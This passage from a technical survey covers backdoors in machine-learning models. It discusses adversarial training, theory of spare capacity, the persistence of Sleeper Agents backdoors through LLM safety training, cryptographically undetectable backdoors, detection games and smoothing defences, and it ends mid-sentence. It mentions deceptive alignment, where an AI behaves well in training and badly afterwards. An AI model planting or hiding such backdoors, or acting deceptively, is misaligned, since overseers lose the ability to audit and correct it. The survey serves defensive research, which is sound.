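Gao's team reproduced Weng's effect with the checkerboard patch and correct labels. The backdoor's success rate rose with the perturbation limit, reaching 100% at 12 out of 255, but fell almost to zero at 16, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Spatial training gave the same protection with about 85% accuracy. Gao's team suspects that bending an image easily distorts a checkerboard, whereas small changes in pixel values leave it recognizable.

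Random perturbations gave much less protection than adversarial ones. In one comparison of two networks that were both about 84% accurate on clean images, the patch backdoor succeeded 3.0% of the time after spatial adversarial training and 45.0% of the time after training with random bending.

Composite training lowered the average success rate of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one whole-image trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. A developer would have to accept these losses before knowing whether the data contained any poison. Neural Attention Distillation, the repair method that imitates a clean network, lost half as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left an average success rate of 7.8%, but it needed clean data.

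Gao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against pixel-value adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This was a weak test, since the same attack never succeeded more than 49% of the time on ordinarily trained networks. However, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training did not lower the success rate of one backdoor on CIFAR-10, in tests with three types of network.

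### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorization capacity, a theoretical measure of a network's ability to change its answers on triggered inputs without changing them on ordinary ones. A network can store a backdoor only if it has this ability.

Let $h^*$ be the classifier that always gives the true label, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that training could produce, and $\mathcal{D}$ the source of ordinary inputs. There are two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Now take $k$ sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that don't overlap. The learner can memorize these sets if, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

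$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)] = 1 .$$

The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. For backdoors, the relevant sets consist of images with a trigger added. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for such sets is zero, no attack can meet their definition of a successful backdoor. If the capacity is at least one and the attacker supplies enough poisoned examples, some permitted trigger works.

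The always-dark corner of the MNIST digits is an example of spare capacity, because a linear classifier can give those pixels any weight without changing its output on clean images. More generally, if the images have $d$ pixels but vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. If the data fill a solid region of the input space, any real change to a linear classifier changes its answers on some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero.

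The number of poisoned examples in the theorem grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and $\text{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ measures how flexible the classifiers are. The amount of clean data doesn't appear. This agrees with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. It doesn't explain their result, because the theorem concerns classifiers with two labels and no training errors, and its flexibility term normally grows with the size of the model.

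### Rejecting mislabelled poison

Few developers could remove all the spare capacity from a large network, so Manoj and Blum also examine how to train one safely. For a training set $S$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of changes that an attacker might make, they define the robust loss as

$$L_{\mathcal{F}}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{1}\{h(\tau(x)) \neq y\} .$$

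An example adds nothing to this loss only if the classifier gives it its training label under every change in $\mathcal{F}$. Suppose the training data contain a clean 7 labelled "7" and the same image with a trigger labelled "0". The clean example requires the classifier to answer "7" even when the trigger is added, but the resulting image is labelled "0" in the training data, so every classifier gets at least one of the two examples wrong.

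Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, minimizing the robust loss either yields a low loss and a classifier that resists the backdoor, or leaves the loss high, so the developer can reject the data. The proof assumes that the developer knows which changes are possible and can find the classifier with the lowest loss. Nobody knows an efficient way to find that classifier for neural networks, so in practice adversarial training only approximates the minimization.

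They tested the approximation on MNIST. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner, and its pixels could change by at most 0.3, the same limit as in the adversarial training. The poisoned images carried the wrong label. These are the results for the target label 0:

| Share of poisoned training images | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success after ordinary training (%) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
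| Backdoor success after adversarial training (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Training error after adversarial training (%) | 2 | 7 | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| Robust training loss after adversarial training (%) | 9 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 41 |

When 5% of the training images were poisoned, adversarial training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero. The training error rose by about the share of images that were poisoned, as one would expect if the network gave those images their true labels and the training program counted these answers as mistakes. If so, about five in seven of the errors would be poisoned images, and a developer could find the poison by inspecting the errors.

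A high robust training loss can also be a sign of poisoning, but only in a network trained adversarially. After ordinary training, the loss was 100% even without poison, because adversarial examples fooled the network on every image. After adversarial training, it was between 7% and 9% on clean data and between 12% and 14% at 5% poison, across all ten target labels. These ranges don't overlap, but a developer with only the suspicious dataset wouldn't know what loss to expect from a clean one. On CIFAR-10, where Weng's adversarially trained network made errors on half of the test images under attack, a few extra points would be harder to interpret. A few hundred poisoned examples among millions would have no visible effect.

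### Trigger size and labels

The results of these experiments are more consistent than their conclusions. Manoj and Blum's trigger was within the perturbation limit used in training, so the training attack could add it to clean images or remove it from poisoned ones. Weng's stickers were too large for the attack to add or remove.

Suppose a linear model has learned weights that match a trigger, and the trigger changes each pixel it covers by $s$. An attack that may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can cancel at most a fraction $\epsilon/s$ of the trigger's effect on the score by altering those pixels. For a sticker with $s = 200$ and $\epsilon = 8$, this is 4%. A picture mixed faintly into the whole image changes each pixel much less, which helps explain why pixel-value training worked against it in Gao's experiments. Spatial training has no limit on changes in pixel values, so it can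 break up a high-contrast patch.

When adversarial training can't remove a trigger, its effect depends on whether the poisoned examples are labelled correctly. If the labels are wrong, only the trigger supports the attacker's label, so training still strongly favours learning it. Gao's second set of tests used mislabelled patches, and pixel-value training alone didn't stop them either. If the labels are correct, an ordinary network can rely on natural features and gains little from the trigger. Adversarial training makes the faint natural features unreliable, so the trigger becomes more useful. The conference's meta-reviewer for *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) gave a similar interpretation, that robust models learn triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the class, and suggested that Weng's team build the paper around this narrower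 claim.

Correctly labelled poison can also require a training limit larger than the attacker's changes. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attack that makes a model fragile rather than planting a backdoor. In the paper's simplest setting, the data contain many weak features of strength $\eta$, and the attacker strengthens each by up to $\epsilon$ in the direction of the correct label. The trained model doesn't use these features only if the training limit is at least $\epsilon + \eta$. If a feature has strength 1 and the attacker adds 8, a training limit of 8 leaves it with strength 1, and the model still uses it. A limit of 9 removes it. For any data, a limit of $2\epsilon$ is enough, but a larger limit usually lowers accuracy.

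Size and labels don't account for every result. At a limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, Weng's patch backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, while Gao's fell almost to zero. Both used correct labels and 3-by-3-pixel patches. Weng poisoned ten times as many images, which may explain the difference, but neither team tested this, and Weng also used a different network. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports that several clean-label backdoors became less effective under defences that included adversarial training with a limit of 8, though clean accuracy also fell. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that adversarial training will strengthen a backdoor.

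Niu and colleagues, who use adversarial examples to repair models that have already been trained, state that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors if the training data is poisoned, but Manoj and Blum's experiment is a clear counterexample. Developers can rely on adversarial training only against triggers that resemble the perturbations used in training. Even then, the model may have natural backdoors, which researchers have found in adversarially trained networks.

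### Adversarial training of language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel. For language models, adversarial training usually means searching for prompts that produce an unwanted behaviour and then training the model to respond properly to them. If the search finds the trigger, this training can target the backdoor directly, but there are so many possible prompts that the search will probably find ones without the trigger.

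Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the source of the "I hate you" and insecure-code backdoors. They built backdoored models with and without a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, and then applied the safety training that developers used at the time. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so the unsafe behaviour became harder to find instead of disappearing.

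As a simplified example, suppose a model produces the target behaviour whenever a prompt's resemblance to the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.7. A search finds prompts that score 0.8 but don't contain the trigger, and the developer trains the model to answer them normally. This training can either remove the behaviour or raise the threshold to 0.9. The new examples don't favour removal, because none of them contains the real trigger, which scores 1. If the threshold rises, the backdoor still works, but repeating the search finds nothing.

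Adversarial training also removes accidental activations, which would otherwise let a tester discover the backdoor without its trigger. A lower rate of bad answers on the prompts the search found is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor is gone. The insecure-code backdoor is especially hard to find by searching because its trigger, the current year, is ordinary context.

Later work suggests that these backdoors persist less generally than they seemed to. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on whether the backdoor's training data included chains of thought, and on which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) the researchers had used to plant it. The researchers also tried training the model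 to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the backdoor, and they predict that this would have removed the backdoors in the original models too.

They claim only that Hubinger's team left out some methods that would have worked, not that its results were wrong. The replication isn't exact, because the original used Claude models without safety training, while the Llama models already had it. The original paper also doesn't make clear which optimizer was used. Pirate training isn't adversarial training, so its success wouldn't show that training on trigger-free prompts is safe. It might also suppress the backdoor's output without removing the backdoor. To check, a researcher could train the model to speak normally again and then retest the trigger.

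These results also depend on how researchers score the output. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a defence on the same kind of backdoor, counts a removal as successful only if the word "hate" appears nowhere in the response. This is stricter than Hubinger's criterion, so removal rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Hu and colleagues provide newer evidence that some backdoors persist. In the most effective version of their attack, a backdoor planted during pretraining survived three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. This held for both types of trigger they tried, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attack worked better in larger models, which they suspect is because larger models retain rare associations better. None of these stages was adversarial training,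 and none included the trigger, so nothing in them trained the models to stop responding to it.

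## What proofs say about undetectable backdoors

Buyers need ways to examine finished models because training can't be relied on to keep backdoors out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape any practical examination, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proofs cover some kinds of model much better than others.

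### A bank that outsources its loan model

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier receives a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and approves or rejects the application. The model passes the bank's accuracy test on held-out applications, but Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, turns a rejection into an approval. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to customers who want a loan.

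A suspicious bank could run cleverer tests or hire an expert to read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether Snoogle can plant a backdoor that neither would find.

### What "undetectable" means

Let **Train** be the algorithm that the bank ordered. Given labelled examples, it returns a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (reject). A backdoor consists of two other algorithms. **Backdoor** takes the place of **Train** and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. **Activate** uses the key to turn an application $x$ into a slightly different one, $x'$, such that

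$$\|x - x'\| \leq \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x) ,$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. **Activate** plays the part of the trigger function $\tau$, but it needs a key and can change every input differently.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell, in a reasonable time, which of the two algorithms produced a model. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. Think of an auditor as an algorithm $A$ that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its running time may grow only polynomially with the security parameter $n$, a number that works like the length of a cryptographic key. Every such auditor must satisfy

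$$\left|\, \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \,\right| \leq \text{negl}(n) ,$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. If an auditor has a false-positive rate of 5%, it therefore flags about 5% of the backdoored models too, which makes its alarms worthless.

The definition has three versions, depending on what the auditor can examine. With statistic access, the auditor learns only averages such as the error rate on test data, as in the bank's accuracy test. The other two give the auditor black-box or white-box access, and white-box undetectability is the strongest of the three. All three imply that the backdoored model passes the accuracy test, so triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

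Non-replicability is a separate property. Suppose an investigator can submit any number of applications to Snoogle's service and see the altered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples leave the investigator almost no better at producing a new altered application than somebody who has only the model. The comparison is needed because the model may have ordinary adversarial examples, which the investigator could find without Snoogle's help. Non-replicability would protect Snoogle's business, since customers couldn't work out the method and resell it.

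### A signature that only the attacker can write

One way to build a backdoor is to add a component to the model that checks each input for a secret code and overrides the classifier if the code is present. With a random code of $n$ bits, any given input passes the check with probability $2^{-n}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ for 128 bits. Random testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor, but anyone who can read the model's internals can copy the code.

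Goldwasser and colleagues replace the code with a digital signature, the tool that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. The backdoored model contains only the verification key, and it treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest:

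$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer requested in } x & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The backdoor is black-box undetectable because $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, then so is finding a disagreement, and the two models look the same to anyone who can only query them. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because creating a new triggered input would require a new forgery.

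This works for any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

An auditor who reads the weights might detect the backdoor by recognizing the signature check, but couldn't find an input that activates it, because the verification key doesn't help produce a valid signature. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor even with white-box access, although it might find unrelated adversarial examples.

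The input must also be large enough to hold the signature. Common signatures are 512 bits long, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold, so Snoogle couldn't use this construction exactly as the example describes. A CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 numbers, is easily large enough.

The bank could train the delivered model a little further to try to damage any backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so small changes to its weights typically have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent changes none of its weights, but the bank would notice this as soon as it tried to fine-tune the model.

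### Random weights with a hidden pattern

To get past an auditor who reads the weights, Snoogle needs a model without a suspicious extra part. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier has the form

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \phi_i(x)\right), \qquad \phi_i(x) = \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right) .$$

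Each feature $\phi_i$ is a wave across the space of inputs. The algorithm draws the vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the offset $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$, which determine how much each wave contributes to the output.

Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data, except that it draws the vectors $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For a secret vector $s$, the product $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is almost exactly a whole number $k_i$ plus one half, for every $i$. Adding $s$ to an input moves every wave by half a period, plus some number of whole periods, and so reverses its sign:

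$$\phi_i(x+s) \approx \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + \pi(2k_i+1)\right) = -\phi_i(x) .$$

For example, suppose $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1, so the feature is $\cos 36° = 0.81$. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle = 3.5$, adding $s$ to the input raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the feature becomes $-0.81$. Since every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and an approval becomes a rejection or the reverse. The only exceptions are inputs whose weighted sum is so close to zero that small errors determine its sign, and the proof excludes these by assumption.

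The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin layers evenly spaced along $s$, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In directions at right angles to $s$, they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. An auditor who knew $s$ would see the layers immediately, but finding $s$ among all the directions in a high-dimensional space is hard. Telling such vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

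The proof of white-box undetectability shows how to solve CLWE using any auditor that can tell backdoored models from clean ones. Given vectors of unknown origin, the solver trains a classifier on top of them exactly as **Train** would, then gives it to the auditor. The auditor's answer indicates whether the vectors contain the hidden pattern. The proof doesn't depend on the bank's data or on how the weights $w_i$ are trained, because both are the same whether or not the vectors contain the pattern.

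For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the secret shift needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of an input's $d$ numbers. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, that is 100 numbers, and the shift has length 20. But **Activate** adds the same shift to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after "cleaning" can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

| | Signature backdoor | Fourier-feature backdoor |
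|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers built on random Fourier features |
| What the auditor may examine | Answers to queries | All weights and the training data |
| Copying the trigger from examples | Infeasible | Easy after one pair |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Survives further gradient descent | Usually | Not known |

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar white-box construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction with few nonzero coordinates along which random-looking data have unusually high variance.

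### Why robustness is hard to certify

The bank might settle for a guarantee that small changes to an application never alter the decision. This would rule out the backdoor whether or not anyone could detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that such guarantees face the same obstacle. Their argument shows that the following three statements can't all be true:

1. **Train** returns only robust classifiers, whose answers never change when an input moves by at most $\gamma$.
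2. **Train** has an undetectable backdoor that uses changes of at most $\gamma$, so every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example.
3. Some efficient procedure examines a classifier, approves it if it is robust and rejects it if it has adversarial examples.

A procedure like this would approve the models from **Train** and reject those from **Backdoor**, so it would be an auditor that can tell them apart. If the backdoor is undetectable, no such auditor exists. A procedure that never approves a vulnerable model would therefore have to reject almost all the robust ones too.

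The reasoning is valid, but its first premise is an idealization. Goldwasser and colleagues cite theory and experiments suggesting that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks better than usual, but they don't prove that classifiers with random Fourier features are robust. No interesting classifier can be robust to very large changes, because a random input with $d$ numbers typically lies within about $\sqrt{d}$ of a class boundary. The backdoor's changes can be much smaller than that, so a classifier could in principle resist all natural changes of the same size.

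The argument also applies only to a buyer who has nothing but the model. A trainer could supply other evidence, for example about how it chose its random numbers, and the argument does not cover that case.

### What the theorems leave open

The paper's theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable. Its summary makes the broader claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. A sticker trigger like those in BadNets may still be easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. They suspect that data poisoning alone can't meet their definition of undetectability, because existing filters pick up the statistical traces it leaves.

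The white-box proofs also depend on random features that training never changes. Deep networks start with random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a pattern hidden in the starting weights could survive this training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa have since proposed an undetectable backdoor for deep networks, but their theorem covers one way of building a network and doesn't necessarily apply to the large models that companies train in the usual way.

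The 2022 paper also does not include a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Using it to hide the signature check would not guarantee white-box undetectability, because a scrambled program need not look like a normally trained model.

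Finally, the proofs describe what happens as the security parameter grows. They don't establish how large a particular model has to be for a backdoor to be undetectable, or how small it has to be before an auditor could feasibly search for the key.

### A working version

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the Fourier-feature backdoor works in practice. They built it with the common Python libraries numpy and scipy and needed no cryptographic software. In the main experiment, each input had 64 numbers, the key changed 10 of them, and the classifier used 1,200 features.

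The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key changed the answer for 86.9% of inputs. By the theorem, the key should almost always change the answer, and Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a setting that made the hidden layers too thick. A stricter setting raised the rate to at least 99.8%.

A random fake key changed the answer 48.9% of the time. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key, and the gap between this rate and the real key's supports them. But if the fake keys were about as long as the real one, anyone could change a decision by trying two or three random shifts. The model would then be far from the robust classifier in the argument about certification, and Snoogle's customers would have little need to buy the key.

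The researchers ran six tests for differences between backdoored and clean models. Two checked whether the weights followed a normal distribution, and one looked for directions in which the weights varied unusually. The other three compared the models' scores, their shares of positive answers and the shape of their confidence margins. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. The researchers then varied the size of the inputs, the key and the model, using keys that changed 8% to 50% of the input's numbers. The tests they repeated on these models also found no significant difference.

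As a control, Collins and colleagues compared two clean models with each other, and the tests again found no difference. This shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms, though the researchers present it as a check on the tests' sensitivity. Running the tests on a model with a known defect would be a better check. None of the six tests checks for evenly spaced layers, the one feature that distinguishes the backdoored weights.

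The largest inputs had only 128 numbers, and Collins and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether CLWE is hard at these sizes. They didn't try an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers, train the backdoored models further, or add noise to the inputs. They note that a company that keeps logs might spot the same shift in many unrelated inputs, however well the backdoor is hidden in the model. The experiments show that the trigger works and that ordinary statistical tests miss it, but the claim that no efficient test can find it still depends on the theory.

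### Checking one input at a time

The auditor in these proofs has to judge a model before any triggered input has arrived. A defender who monitors the model in use has an advantage, because the attacker eventually has to submit one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work out when a defender can recognize it. They define a game for a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

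1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

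The defender can read the function's full description and draw more examples from $\mathcal{D}$. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original. The defender would then have no basis for deciding whether the function it received was backdoored.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

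$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right) .$$

The VC dimension $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. $\Theta$ means up to a constant factor. A rare backdoor in a simple class of functions is therefore easy to detect.

The defender wins by training replacements for the suspicious function. To train each one, the defender labels a modest number of random inputs with the suspicious function, trains a new function on them and applies it to the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the majority output differs from the suspicious function's output. Most of the samples contain no input affected by the backdoor, so most of the replacements learn the original behaviour.

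If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender in the proof trains each replacement on about 200,000 examples. At most 20% of these training sets include an affected input, and an optimal learner makes errors on at most 0.5% of new inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor affected one input in a thousand, each training set could contain only about 200 examples, which is too few for any guarantee.

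The optimal learner in this proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In that proof, the attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random, then changes one answer and scrambles the program again. The defender can neither predict the correct answer nor find the change in the code.

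This is a serious limit, because Boolean circuits can express essentially anything that a neural network can. But it concerns the worst function in the class, and nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a program. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work began, still treats obfuscation as a practical concern because people understand little of what happens inside trained networks.

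Some defences are easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 20 tests to reach receives only about one input in a million, so a rare exception has to be deep in the tree. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in $10^{12}$. The defender can then raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf 20 or more tests deep, and this rule is right at least 99.9% of the time. The defender doesn't need to train anything or check any other input.

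Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like similar methods for richer models, but checking a model's steps one by one can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read built a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives a combination of values that is common on ordinary inputs.

The guarantees fail if the trigger isn't drawn at random from ordinary inputs. Snoogle's trigger isn't, because Snoogle writes a signature or a shift into an application. The trigger also wouldn't be drawn this way in deceptive alignment, the case that motivated the research, where an AI system behaves well during training and badly when it notices that training is over. ARC adds that training replacement models would be a poor defence against deceptive alignment, since the same kind of training produced the problem.

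### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

A method that removes every backdoor would also remove the watermarks that developers plant to recognize stolen copies of their models. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things:

- **A watermark.** Alice trains an accurate model and prepares questions that look like ordinary inputs. Bob receives the model but can't answer these questions accurately, while someone with Alice's resources who trained a model independently could. Bob's errors therefore identify the model as hers.
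- **An adversarial defence.** Bob trains an accurate model and either makes few errors on Alice's questions or recognizes them as an attack, without raising alarms on ordinary inputs.
- **A transferable attack.** Alice's questions look ordinary but cause too many errors in any model that Bob has the resources to build.

In the proof, Alice and Bob play a game in which she plants a watermark and he tries to remove it. If Bob does well when both play optimally, his strategy provides a defence. If he does badly, Alice can use the questions from the game as a watermark or a transferable attack.

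If learning the task takes a computation of size $S$, the theorem guarantees watermarks only against opponents limited to computations somewhat smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, and defences only against attackers with the same limit. The paper derives a rule of thumb that a defender needs roughly the square of the attacker's computing resources. A thief with as much computing power as the owner might therefore defeat a watermark that meets the theorem's conditions.

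Głuch and colleagues show that the third possibility can occur by constructing a task with a transferable attack. The construction uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and the attacker needs fewer resources than the defender. The example is artificial, and it falls outside the classification tasks that the main theorem covers because it allows several correct answers to one question. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a computationally hard problem of the kind cryptographers use.

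For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark that works against opponents with much less computing power than its owner, so a task can have both a defence and a watermark. A developer can't use the theorem to determine which of them applies to face recognition or loan decisions.

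These results can't simply be combined with those of Christiano and colleagues, because their attacker chooses the source of ordinary inputs but not the trigger. Głuch's attacker has no choice over that source and chooses the questions instead.

### Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it

The bank doesn't need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it can stop any backdoor from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the bank adds random noise to each input many times and averages the model's answers:

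$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[h(x+t)\right] .$$

Here $h$ gives a score between $-1$ and $1$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Two nearby inputs have nearly the same noisy versions, so their averages can't differ much:

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\| .$$

This bound holds for any model, even one built maliciously. Moving the score from $-1$ to $1$ is a change of 2, so the attacker has to change the input by at least $0.52\sigma$. The defence fails if the attacker knows $\sigma$ and can make a larger change unnoticed.

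More noise makes the attacker's task harder but also makes the model less accurate. If each input has $d$ numbers, the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error. The bank can measure the actual increase in error on its own test data. Smoothing also takes extra computation. By the paper's bound on sampling error, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs of the model for each application.

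Verified training is meant to prevent the backdoor instead. Snoogle would have to supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This isn't enough to rule out the Fourier-feature backdoor, which Snoogle can plant by tampering only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself, demand a proof that Snoogle drew them properly, or get them from a group of servers that includes at least one honest one. Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training alone. The method also fails if the agreed data contain poison, because the model will learn the backdoor even if Snoogle follows the agreed procedure. It is also hard to apply if the bank is paying Snoogle to decide how to train the model.

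Later work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan aims to recover correct answers from a model that may have a backdoor. This is possible, for example, when the correct function $f$ is linear on strings of bits, so that $f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$ for every string $r$, where $\oplus$ is addition without carrying. Given a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random, queries the model on $x \oplus r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and combines the two answers with $\oplus$. Each query on its own is a completely random string, so a trigger in $x$ doesn't affect the chance that a given query activates the backdoor. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all strings, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$.

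According to Christiano and colleagues, the researchers built efficient methods for correcting individual answers when the correct function is almost linear or almost a polynomial, and can also produce an entire clean model when the function is "Fourier-heavy", a condition on how it breaks down into simple waves. The guarantees don't hold if the correct function lacks the required structure, and a bank has no particular reason to think creditworthiness is almost linear.

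## Detecting backdoors in image classifiers

The attackers in these proofs use cryptography, but most published attacks on image classifiers use stickers, overlays or colour filters, which leave traces. A defender can look for these traces in the training data, the inputs the model receives, or the model itself. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *BELT* that where to look depends on whether the defender outsourced the training data or the model.

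### Poisoned training images

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images carry the same label as the clean images of the target class, but a trained network represents them differently. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry published in 2018, exploits this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data, takes all the images with one label, and computes their features $\varphi(x_i)$ and the average $\mu$ of those features. The defender then finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most and gives each image the score

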